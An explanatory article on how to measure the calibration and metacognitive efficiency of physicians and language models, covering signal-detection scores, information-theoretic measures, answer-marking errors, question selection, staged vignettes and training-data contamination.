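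The same two rates also give the position of the cutoff, so caution alone doesn't lower a physician's d'. Neurologists caught 25.7 of the 30 urgent cases and raised 6.8 false alarms, while general practitioners caught 19.4 and raised 2.8. The two groups didn't differ reliably in d', so the neurologists seem to have had a lower cutoff for urgency rather than a better ability to distinguish urgent cases. An earlier vignette experiment, *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, used the same method on 168 emergency physicians. Many were poor at telling which injured patients needed a trauma center, and most also had a high threshold for sending patients to one.

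Meta-d' applies this reasoning to confidence. The calculation imagines an ideal observer who has the same lean towards one option as the physician and bases confidence entirely on how far each impression lies from the cutoff. For any given d', the theory predicts how often such an observer would be highly confident when right and when wrong. The researcher finds the d' that best reproduces the physician's actual pattern of confidence, and calls it meta-d'. Metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio, compares it with the physician's real skill:

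$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If a physician's M-ratio is 1, their confidence ratings are as informative as the evidence behind their decisions allows. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual interpretation of other values: a ratio below 1 means some of that evidence was lost before the confidence rating, and a ratio above 1 means the rating used information that the decision did not, perhaps a fact that came to mind a moment later.

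The correction is large. An ideal observer with no bias towards either option is right 69% of the time at a d' of 1 and 93% of the time at a d' of 3. The M-ratio is 1 in both cases, but the theoretical AUROC2 rises from about 0.66 to about 0.90. When the curves are far apart, errors fall just past the cutoff, where confidence is low, and most right answers lie well away from it. When the curves overlap heavily, right and wrong answers lie at similar distances from the cutoff.

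Real data show much the same pattern. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using published experiments in which people made simple visual judgments. From the hardest to the easiest versions of a task, AUROC2 rose by 2.3 standard deviations on average, while the M-ratio fell by 0.2. The M-ratio had faults, including a mild tendency to rise when people gave higher confidence ratings overall, but no other measure was clearly better.

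### What the headache experiment found

The physicians were right on 78.6% of the vignettes, but their average confidence was 87.5%, a bias of about +9 points. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident. The physicians' M-ratio was 0.598, which implies a meta-d' of about 1.06, so their confidence was roughly as informative as that of an ideal observer who gets 70% of such cases right.

The typical physician was only 4 points more confident in right decisions than in wrong ones. A reader would learn little from a single rating of 88%, but the difference was consistent enough to show up clearly across thousands of decisions. High accuracy could partly explain the narrow range, since physicians who are sure of most cases have little room left on the scale.

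Physicians' average confidence was also about the same whether a vignette had no red flags, one, or several, even though vignettes with one were much harder. About 87% of the physicians solved the typical vignette with no flag or with several, compared with 58% for the typical vignette with one. When physicians were wrong, they were slightly more confident if they had judged an urgent patient non-urgent (84%) than if they had raised a false alarm (82%), although sending home a patient with a dangerous headache is the worse mistake.

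More accurate physicians weren't more confident. They had less bias, but that follows almost automatically, because confidence hardly varied with skill.

At the end, the physicians estimated how many of the sixty vignettes they had got right. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that these estimates were almost 10 points too low on average, so physicians who were overconfident in single decisions were underconfident about the whole set. This result is hard to accept as it stands, because the median estimate they report, 83.3%, is higher than the physicians' median accuracy of 78.3%.

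The 0.598 describes the group and is a poor guide to any one doctor. Rahnev recommends at least 100 decisions per person, and found that with only 50, scores from two halves of the same person's data agreed poorly. Lakhlifi and colleagues had 60 per physician, so they used a statistical model that estimates the group's ratio from everyone's data together. Collecting more decisions would only partly solve the problem. In the one suitable dataset Rahnev had, M-ratios from 400 decisions on one day agreed only moderately with those from another day (a reliability of 0.42, where 1 is perfect). A hospital shouldn't use the M-ratio to decide which of its doctors have good self-knowledge.

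### The same measure on language models

Researchers can test a model on far more cases than any physician would complete. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three somewhat older models between 10,000 and 20,000 sentences for each of three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 with every answer, and each sentence went into a new conversation.

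| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
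| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1. Every model's confidence was informative, but less so than the model's skill allowed.

DeepSeek's results show why the correction matters. DeepSeek was much worse at spotting missing words than at judging tone, and its confidence became less informative roughly in proportion, so its M-ratio stayed at about 0.7. Its AUROC2 fell from 0.80 to 0.57, barely better than chance, which on its own would look like a collapse in self-knowledge. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on tone had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower M-ratio.

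The low AUROC2 figures probably reflect the models' limited use of the confidence scale as well as their skill. The models used all five confidence levels only on the tone task, and Mistral mostly used just two on the other tasks. Using few levels produces many ties, and each tie counts as half, which pulls AUROC2 towards 0.50.

For a hospital, the uncorrected number is sometimes the right one. If DeepSeek's confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers on some task, it makes no practical difference that a more skilled model would have had more information on which to base its confidence. The M-ratio is useful for deciding whether a developer should work on the model's skill or its confidence.

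### Why the models and physicians can't be ranked together

The models had higher M-ratios (0.65 to 0.90) than the physicians (0.60), but the two experiments don't show that the models have better metacognition, mainly because the M-ratio depends on how much the difficulty of the cases varies.

Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, illustrate how mixing easy and hard items can inflate estimates of metacognitive ability. Suppose half the items are impossible and half are trivial. People will get about 75% right, and they can rate their confidence almost perfectly by noticing which items are trivial. Rating confidence is much harder for a group that gets 75% right on items of equal, medium difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming also reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people compared faint visual patterns. The average M-ratio was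 0.18 higher when they included every difficulty level than when they included only each person's most common one. This difference is larger than the gap between the physicians and DeepSeek.

Difficulty surely varies more within one set of items, the headache vignettes or the sentences, than within the other, but nobody has measured by how much. *Measuring metacognitive performance* points out that the mix of easy and hard items can also differ between subjects, so the inflation can differ too, whereas a fixed inflation would cancel out in a comparison.

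The tasks also have little in common. Lakhlifi and colleagues note that 0.598 is typical of people making perceptual judgments but low for memory tasks, so people's ratios depend on what they are judging. According to *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, whether efficiency in one domain correlates with efficiency in another depends on the form of the task. Mistral's ratio ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 even across three tasks that all used short English sentences. The confidence scales also differed, and a scale's format can change the result.

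A fair comparison would give the models the headache vignettes, which Lakhlifi and colleagues share on request, with the same instructions and scale. Sixty vignettes would be too few to test one model, though. Running each one a hundred times would show how much the model's answers vary, but the test would still cover only sixty patients, so someone would have to write several hundred more vignettes.

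### When there are more than two possible answers

In most diagnosis, physicians have to come up with one disease out of hundreds rather than choose between two options. A physician who reads about a breathless woman with a swollen calf, for example, has to think of "pulmonary embolism." Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that the M-ratio has no proper meaning for open questions like this.

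In the headache task, the researchers calculated d' by comparing the physicians' choices with the type of case, urgent or not, and meta-d' by comparing their confidence with whether each choice was right. Open questions don't divide into two types like this. An analyst can apply the method anyway by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two types and high and low confidence as the two choices. But then d' and meta-d' both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so dividing one by the other gives a number near 1 for any model, however informative its confidence is.

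The remaining variation has another cause. Cacioli found that the forced M-ratios of four models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the spread of confidence among wrong answers relative to right ones. An earlier version of the paper used these M-ratios to compare the models, and its conclusion about which had the more efficient confidence reversed when Cacioli replaced the measure.

The objection seems right, and nobody cited here really disputes it. Servajean and Servajean, who recommend meta-d' wherever it applies, accept that relabelling answers as right or wrong can break its assumptions. Their tasks and the headache vignettes had two options, so the objection doesn't affect those results. But the M-ratio can't be used for the older physician experiments with free-text diagnoses, or for most tests of models.

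Cacioli's substitute builds on Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, who proposed measuring how much confidence tells an onlooker about accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* tested related measures on people who matched faces. Cacioli's version, meta-I₂ᵣ, is a fraction:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

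The denominator of meta-I₂ᵣ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence. The numerator is the average amount by which seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Models A and B are each right 70% of the time, so the uncertainty for each is 0.88 bits. When B gives 95% confidence, 0.59 bits remain, and when it gives 75%, 0.92 bits remain. The average across B's answers is 0.69 bits. B's confidence therefore removes 0.19 of the 0.88 bits, which gives a meta-I₂ᵣ of 0.22. A's confidence removes none, so its score is 0.

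With few answers, chance can make confidence look informative. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence ratings among the answers 2,000 times, measuring the information that appears by chance, and subtracting it.

The measure doesn't require a two-choice task or bell curves, and rescaling B's percentages doesn't change it. But it ignores direction, so a model that was reliably *less* confident when right would also get a high score. A tester should therefore check that AUROC2 is above 0.50.

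A more serious limitation is that meta-I₂ᵣ adjusts for the share of right answers but not for how much evidence the answerer had. The ideal observers with a d' of 1 and a d' of 3 would score about 0.06 and 0.32, even though both use their evidence perfectly. The M-ratio is designed to remove this kind of difference. In Cacioli's own data, meta-I₂ᵣ ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC2 on both question sets. It is a good measure of how informative confidence is, but calling it efficiency overstates what it measures.

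### The marker can be wrong too

All of these scores depend on the answers being marked correctly. Cacioli ran four small open models on 8,000 trivia and search-engine questions at seven settings of randomness, which produced 224,000 answers. Cacioli used the average token probability of each answer as its confidence. A program marked an answer correct if it matched one on a list of approved answers or was spelled almost the same way.

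The program often rejected right answers when a model put them inside a longer sentence. Human judges checked 1,200 answers and found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed the program to accept any response that contained an approved answer word for word, which raised its agreement with the human judges from 0.76 to 0.86. He published the recalculated results in July 2026. The table gives the results for the trivia questions at one randomness setting.

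| Model | Right, old marking | Right, new marking | meta-I₂ᵣ, old | meta-I₂ᵣ, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Under the old marking, less accurate models always had more informative confidence, but this pattern mostly reflected how the answers were marked. Under the new marking, Mistral, the wordiest of the four models, fell from first place to third. The inverse relation is now weaker on the trivia questions (a rank correlation of −0.80, from only four models) and absent on the search-engine questions. Cacioli still describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both sets, but the paper's table shows a lower score for Mistral on the search-engine questions (0.085,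 compared with 0.108 for Gemma).

Some results still held. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions, so a good score on general trivia may not carry over to medicine. Models with a higher meta-I₂ᵣ also gained more accuracy when Cacioli discarded the less confident half of their answers. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, and Gemma's from 63% to 80%.

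Marking errors made a model look worse in the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, but in Cacioli's data they made Mistral's confidence look much more informative than it was. One possible explanation is that the program marked answers wrong for being long, and long answers also had lower average token probabilities, so low confidence appeared to predict the errors.

The new marking isn't fully reliable either. In a further check, 18% of the answers still marked wrong were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Diagnoses are probably harder to mark than trivia, because one disease can have several names and it can be unclear whether an answer such as "pneumonia, possibly with a clot" counts as pulmonary embolism. Anyone comparing models should have people check a sample of each model's answers, including those the program accepted.

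### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the form of the answers and on what the confidence numbers mean.

| What the test collects | Suitable scores | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each answer | Bias, calibration by group, Brier score split into its parts | Report how the groups were formed; compare total Brier scores only at similar accuracy |
| A rating with no fixed meaning, such as 0 to 10 | AUROC2 | Bias, ECE and the Brier score don't apply |
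| A choice between two options, with confidence | AUROC2 and the M-ratio | At least 100 decisions, d' above 1, and preferably one level of difficulty |
| An open diagnosis, with confidence | AUROC2 and meta-I₂ᵣ | Marking checked by people; compare only at similar accuracy |
| One estimate of the total score | Estimated minus actual score | Says nothing about single answers |

A d' of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers. When d' is lower, the M-ratio becomes unstable because it divides by a small number. Multiple-choice questions with four or five options should be treated like open diagnoses, since the M-ratio and most related measures apply only to questions with two options.

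For open diagnoses there is still no good way to correct for skill after the fact, so researchers have to control for it in the study design. A researcher comparing a physician with a model could choose cases on which both are right about equally often, then compare AUROC2 directly. This may mean giving the model harder cases, so the two sets of cases must also vary in difficulty by a similar amount.

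Each claim in a long answer, such as a discharge summary or a biography, needs its own confidence number, because some claims may be true and others false. Meyer and colleagues had a model attach confidence to each of 100 claims in short biographies. They found 83 claims supported and five contradicted, and left the 12 they couldn't settle out of the score. The AUROC was high, at 0.88, but average confidence in the five false claims was 83%. A reader who trusted everything above 80% would have accepted most of the false claims. With only five errors, one more or one fewer could have changed the AUROC noticeably, so a test of confidence needs many wrong answers as well as many questions.

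## How should the test cases be chosen?

Using hard cases is the simplest way to collect enough wrong answers for a test of confidence, but it makes almost anyone look overconfident. The same people can look underconfident on easy cases. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. The internists in the 2013 experiment, for instance, were far more overconfident on the harder vignettes than on the easier ones.

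Language models show it too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 36% of the logic puzzles from the American law school admission test right, with an average confidence of 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it got 93% right with an average confidence of 79%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the same logic puzzles right with 98% confidence, so how hard a set is depends on which model is answering.

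A tester could therefore call GPT-4o overconfident or underconfident by choosing one set or the other. Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about how much of the effect comes from the person answering and how much from the test.

### Trick questions and ordinary ones

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to how the questions were chosen. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on cues, and their confidence reflects how often each cue has worked in their experience. Someone asked which of two West German cities is larger might remember that only one has a team in the top football league. Among the country's cities of more than 100,000 people, the one with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who uses this cue and feels about 91% sure will be well calibrated, as long as the pairs in the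 test are representative of those cities.

Quiz writers prefer tricky questions to ordinary ones. For example, almost everyone gets "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" wrong. (The answer is Rome.) Cues that usually work fail on these questions, but the people answering have no reason to feel less sure.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 people and made a question from every pair. Eighty students answered these 300 questions and 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier experiment.

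| Questions | Right answers | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, chosen by researchers | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points |
| Random pairs of cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |

The researchers then picked 50 of the city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones. On these, the students were about as overconfident as they had been on general knowledge. Nothing about the students or their ratings had changed, so the choice of questions alone had made well-calibrated people look overconfident.

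Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random pairs were also much easier, so people may be overconfident on hard questions however the researcher picks them. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tried to settle this by collecting results from 95 sets of selected questions and 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population. All were two-option general-knowledge questions. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds of set, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones.

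Juslin and colleagues then compared only hard sets, matched so that people got 65% right on both the selected and the random ones. People were overconfident by 10 points on the selected sets and by 5 on the random ones. Griffin and Tversky were therefore partly right, since some overconfidence remained on hard questions that nobody had picked for being tricky, though only half as much.

### Noise and luck

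Some of the remaining effect comes from noise in the ratings. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three experiments and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the analysis. They reproduced this with a model in which people's underlying judgments are accurate but random error is added to the numbers they report.

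In an invented example, a physician has a 90% chance of being right on each of 100 cases and a 70% chance on each of another 100, and knows the chance for each case. But on 20 cases of each kind, the physician writes down the other percentage by mistake. Of the 100 cases now marked 90%, 86 are right, so the physician looks overconfident when sure. If we group the cases by difficulty instead, the average rating on the easier hundred is 86% but 90% are right, so the physician looks *under*confident on them. On the harder hundred, the average rating is 74% but 70% are right, so the physician looks overconfident. The recording mistakes alone have produced a hard-easy effect, even though the physician's judgment was perfect and the overall bias is still zero.

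The ends of the scale make this worse. On a two-option question, confidence usually runs from 50% to 100%, so any error in rating an answer makes someone who is purely guessing report too much confidence and someone who is certain report too little.

Luck has a similar effect even without any noise in the ratings. Suppose a physician has a 75% chance of being right on every case, always says 75%, and takes many ten-case tests. The physician will get six or fewer right on more than a fifth of the tests, and look at least 15 points overconfident on those. The physician will get nine or ten right on about a quarter of the tests, and look at least 15 points underconfident on those. If we call the first group of tests hard and the second easy, we will seem to find a hard-easy effect where none exists.

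Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when this happens. Write $a$ for the share of right answers on a test and $c$ for average confidence, so that bias is $c - a$. Across many tests,

$$\text{cov}(a,\; c-a) = \text{cov}(a, c) - \text{var}(a)$$

A negative value means that bias falls as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. The value is always negative when average confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test, as it nearly always does in practice. Merkle concluded that almost every judge will show the effect, even one who is perfectly calibrated on each question, so we can't infer from the effect how a judge arrives at confidence.

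We can remove the part due to luck by splitting the questions in two, using one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure bias. Juslin and colleagues did this with 17 random-question sets from their own laboratory and also corrected for the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, bias fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. They warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a published critique of Erev's paper, took the other side of the dispute. All the questions in the 17 sets were two-option trivia, and results may well differ for a diagnosis with hundreds of possible answers.

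### Tests built from failures

Test builders often select questions far more aggressively than any quiz writer, by discarding the ones that current models answer correctly.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases. It is 90% sure of 500 and right on 450, 70% sure of 300 and right on 210, and 50% sure of 200 and right on 100. Its calibration is perfect. A test builder then keeps only the 240 cases the model missed. If the model gives the same answers again, it will get none of them right with an average confidence of 66%, so it will appear to be 66 points overconfident.

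This result is extreme because the builder selected the cases using the model's own errors. A second model might be just as accurate and well calibrated on the full thousand cases but share only half of the first model's errors at each confidence level.

| Cases given to the second model | Number | Right answers | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Kept, because the first model missed them | 240 | 50% | 66% | +16 points |
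| Discarded | 760 | 84% | 79% | −5 points |

The second model is overconfident on the cases the builder kept for the test and underconfident on the cases the builder discarded. Its metacognitive sensitivity is also lower on the test. Its AUROC2 is 0.72 over all the cases but 0.50 on the kept ones, because there it is right half the time whether its stated confidence is 50%, 70% or 90%. The exact figures depend on how many errors the two models share, and the more they share, the worse the second model looks.

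Humanity's Last Exam resembles the middle row of the table because it screened its questions against leading models. To measure how much the screening adds to the calibration errors, a tester would have to give the same models a random sample of the roughly 57,000 submissions that the screening rejected.

Screening doesn't excuse all of the overconfidence, though. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a wine taster whose friend sometimes brings up an untypical bottle to test him. The taster judges each wine by its usual signs, but expects to get fewer right overall than his confidence in each judgment implies. A model could likewise allow for exam questions often being chosen to mislead. But training a model to lower its confidence whenever a question looks like an exam question would reduce its calibration error on the exam without making its confidence any more useful to a hospital.

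Screening also concentrates faulty reference answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model gets 90% of the other 970 right. It misses 97 of those and is also marked wrong on all 30 faulty ones, unless it happens to share the question writer's mistake. In a test built from these 127 questions, 24% of the reference answers are wrong, up from 3%. This may partly explain why FutureHouse's estimate of faulty chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam was so high.

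### Varying difficulty on purpose

The simplest remedy is to draw cases at random from a defined population, such as every patient who came to one emergency department with breathlessness in a given year. This gives an unbiased estimate of performance on the department's ordinary cases. But a strong model may make so few errors on those cases that researchers learn little about its dangerous errors.

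A tester can instead vary the difficulty deliberately and report the results at each level. Of the 77 studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, only 19 manipulated the complexity or difficulty of the cases. The tester must also set the difficulty without looking at the answers to be scored, or selection and luck will affect the results again.

Michael and colleagues used a test called LifeEval. They told a model a person's sex and current age, asked it to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the exact probability for any guess, so the difficulty of each question is known in advance and luck doesn't affect the scoring.

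The hard-easy effect appeared anyway. For guesses that had to fall within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of being right was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The strength of the effect varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller Anthropic model, hardly adjusted its confidence to the difficulty. Its guesses were almost as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's (53% and 54% likely to be right on average), but its average confidence was 80%, against 53% for Gemini. The five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, adjusted much better than most of the others. So the effect isn't always an artefact of the test, and a graded test can distinguish models that adjust their confidence to difficulty from models that don't.

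In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) applied the same idea to diagnosis. Each vignette described a patient whose memory or thinking had declined, and the model had to choose between probable Alzheimer-type disease and impairment due to depression. Nazzal assembled the vignettes from a bank of findings. Gradual decline and poor recall even with hints counted towards Alzheimer's, while low mood, bad sleep and variable effort counted towards depression. Each finding had a weight that the model couldn't see, and the total placed the vignette at one of five levels, from strong evidence for Alzheimer's to strong evidence for depression, with evenly balanced evidence in the middle.

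Nazzal crossed these five levels with three kinds of information. In clear vignettes, the findings were consistent. In conflicting vignettes, some findings contradicted the others. The third kind lacked useful information, such as a relative's account or a memory test. Each of the 15 combinations had three vignettes, for a total of 45. The model answered each vignette under three wordings of the question, which produced 135 answers. The 27 answers to evenly balanced vignettes could not be scored as right or wrong, which left 108 to score.

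The main model was GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now dated OpenAI model. It got 93.5% of the 108 test cases right with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. For each combination, the table gives the share of right answers and then the average confidence.

| Evidence | Clear | Conflicting | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, Alzheimer's | 100% / 85% | 100% / 81% | 100% / 78% |
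| Moderate, Alzheimer's | 100% / 85% | **44% / 73%** | 78% / 69% |
| Moderate, depression | 100% / 81% | 100% / 76% | 100% / 71% |
| Strong, depression | 100% / 85% | 100% / 83% | 100% / 75% |

When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting findings, the model was 28 points *over*confident. A standard test would have reported only the underconfidence.

The 28-point figure is very uncertain because that cell holds only nine answers, four right and five wrong. If the model's 73% confidence had been accurate and the answers independent, it would still have got four or fewer right about 7% of the time, and this was the worst of 12 cells. The answers weren't independent either, since they came from only three vignettes, each with three wordings. At most three of the five errors can come from one vignette, so a single badly written case can't explain them all. Because five isn't a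 multiple of three, the model must also have changed its diagnosis between wordings of at least one vignette.

The table gives decent evidence that the model leans towards depression. All seven of its errors were Alzheimer's cases that it diagnosed as depression, and it tended to choose depression when the evidence was evenly balanced. Its confidence fell by about 5 points when information was missing, but conflicting findings had no detectable effect on it. A model that leans one way and whose confidence doesn't fall when findings conflict would be overconfident in this kind of case. Nazzal would need 80 to 100 separate vignettes in that cell to measure the overconfidence to within about 10 points either way. More wordings of the same three vignettes wouldn't help much.

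Testing stronger models also requires harder vignettes. GPT-5.5 got all 108 answers right with an average confidence of 79%, so its AUROC2 couldn't be computed without any errors. GPT-5 made only six errors, too few to support Nazzal's comparison between models. Nazzal proposes adding more cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses. This avoids the selection problem if the tester makes cases harder by weakening the evidence rather than by keeping cases that a model has failed.

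### What counts as the right diagnosis

Nazzal's reference diagnoses follow from the weights on the findings. The vignettes don't describe real patients, and no later test confirmed the diagnoses. This hardly matters in the strong cases. In the moderate, conflicting ones, a model that chose depression may have been wrong, or it may have weighted the findings differently from Nazzal in a reasonable way. To check, several neurologists and psychiatrists could diagnose the vignettes without seeing the weights. If they often chose depression too, the 28 points would partly reflect a fault in the reference answers.

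Most medical researchers either fix the criteria for a right answer in advance or, as Aiyer and colleagues found, have expert clinicians judge the answers independently. Marking against a guideline is easy, as with the headache vignettes, but it measures agreement with the guideline, so a physician who departs from it for a good reason is marked wrong.

An expert panel can handle cases that no guideline covers, but its members may share a mistaken belief with the physicians they are grading. The experts should diagnose each case without seeing one another's answers, and the researcher should publish how many chose each diagnosis. If seven out of ten experts choose pulmonary embolism, treating that answer as certainly right makes a sensible 70% confidence in it look underconfident.

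Follow-up, such as a scan, a biopsy or the later course of the illness, is the most independent check. It is available only for patients who had the test or came back, and they may not be typical. Some patients will also turn out to have something that nobody could have inferred from the vignette. If four in five patients like the breathless woman with the swollen calf have a clot, a physician who says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated and still wrong about one patient in five. Including all such patients keeps the test fair, but picking out the surprising ones makes that physician look overconfident. Test cases taken from published case reports are likely to have this bias, because doctors tend to write up cases that surprised them.

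Even a correctly marked vignette differs from a patient, as the comparison of nurses on paper and in a simulation suggested. The vignette's author has already decided which findings are worth mentioning, a decision that is much of a doctor's work. The mix of cases can also make a physician look biased. Nazzal used as many depression vignettes as Alzheimer's ones, but a physician from a clinic where one diagnosis is much more common will bring that experience to the test. A tester can reduce both problems by building vignettes from consecutive patients' records, keeping the irrelevant findings and the natural proportions of diagnoses.

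### Cases the model may already have seen

Researchers have published many of their vignettes, often with the answers, so a model may have seen a case in training and recall it rather than diagnose it. Its high confidence would then be justified on that case, but wouldn't indicate how well it judges its own accuracy on new patients. General medical knowledge learned in training is acceptable, since physicians are also expected to learn from textbooks.

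Michael and colleagues tried to measure the models' exposure to the life tables behind LifeEval. They searched the models' 8,261 written explanations for telltale words, but the search flagged 76% of them, too many to be useful. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each explanation relied on specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence in 22%, weak evidence in 27% and none in the rest. The share with strong evidence was about 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and zero for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.

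The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only the explanations with no evidence of remembered tables. But that left only 35 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 751 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the two models whose bias changed least with difficulty, and their good results may come largely from remembered tables. Memory can't be the whole explanation for good calibration, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average confidence of 53% for guesses that were 54% likely to be right, and only one of its explanations showed strong evidence of the tables. A model can also use a remembered figure without mentioning it, so screening explanations can find exposure but can't rule it out.

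Cases that no model can have seen are safer. A hospital could write them from recent patients and keep them off the internet. Nazzal's method takes less work, since the same bank of findings can produce any number of new vignettes. Testing later models would require new ones, because Nazzal has posted the original 45 online.

Testers can also alter a published case and learn from comparing a model's answers to the two versions. For the breathless woman, they could replace the swollen calf and the long flight with a high fever and rust-coloured phlegm, which point to pneumonia. A model that still answers "pulmonary embolism" with 95% confidence is probably repeating the answer to the original case. Changing only her age or the name of the hospital would be a much weaker test, because the remembered answer would still be right. Physicians need to check each altered case, since changing one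 finding can make the rest of the story implausible.

A tester can also add an irrelevant detail to a case without changing the right answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) did this with problems from a graduate economics exam. The added detail hurt performance most on problems that the models had rated as easy, which may be partly because a model has little room to do worse on a problem it already fails. The models' ratings identified the very hardest problems, but among the rest they barely tracked how often the models succeeded, so testers shouldn't rely on a model's own ratings to sort cases into easy and hard. Adding irrelevant details would also suit an experiment with both physicians and models, because Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that less knowledgeable clinicians are more easily misled by irrelevant features of a case.

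## Does confidence follow the evidence?

A staged vignette reveals a patient's case in parts. After each part, the physician or model gives a diagnosis and a confidence rating, and the researcher checks whether confidence changes when accuracy does. Meyer and colleagues used four stages with internists.

For the woman with the swollen calf, the first stage might include only her age, 58, and her two days of breathlessness. The second could add her chest pain and swollen calf, and the third could add her flight. Suppose people diagnose many cases like this and are right 20% of the time after the first stage and 70% after the third. Their average confidence should be about 20% after the first stage and about 70% after the third. If it is 70% at both stages, they are well calibrated at the end but overconfident by 50 percentage points at the start.

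Asking for a diagnosis early may change the result, because a physician who has written down "pneumonia" may be reluctant to drop it. A researcher can check this by having a second group answer only at the end. The check is easier with a model, because the tester can start a new conversation for every stage, so that the model never sees its earlier answers, and compare the results with those from one continuous conversation.

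### Staged tests of language models

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of confidence measures on cases revealed in stages. It used 583 cases from three datasets: synthetic patients, doctor-patient dialogues, and medical exam questions without the answer options. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, both since replaced by newer models, diagnosed each case from 1% of the information (a single exchange or sentence), then from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The researchers calculated confidence in each diagnosis in up to 27 ways. Ten used token probabilities, thirteen used answer consistency, and four used the model's judgment of its own answer.

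GPT-4.1's accuracy rose roughly linearly as it received more information, and its stated confidence rose too. Across the six levels of information, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.98 or 0.99 on all three datasets.

This correlation is between six pairs of averages. It shows that GPT-4.1 was more confident when it had more information, but a model could do that without good metacognition by giving higher confidence ratings to longer cases. The best version of stated confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUROC2 of only 0.63 to 0.68, depending on the dataset.

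The correlation also doesn't measure the level of confidence. If accuracy rises in equal steps from 10% to 60% while confidence rises in equal steps from 90% to 95%, the correlation is 1, even though the model is overconfident by 80 points at the start and 35 at the end. A staged test should therefore report the bias at each stage. It should also calculate AUROC2 separately for each stage, because pooling the stages would raise the score of a model whose confidence only reflected how much of the case it had seen.

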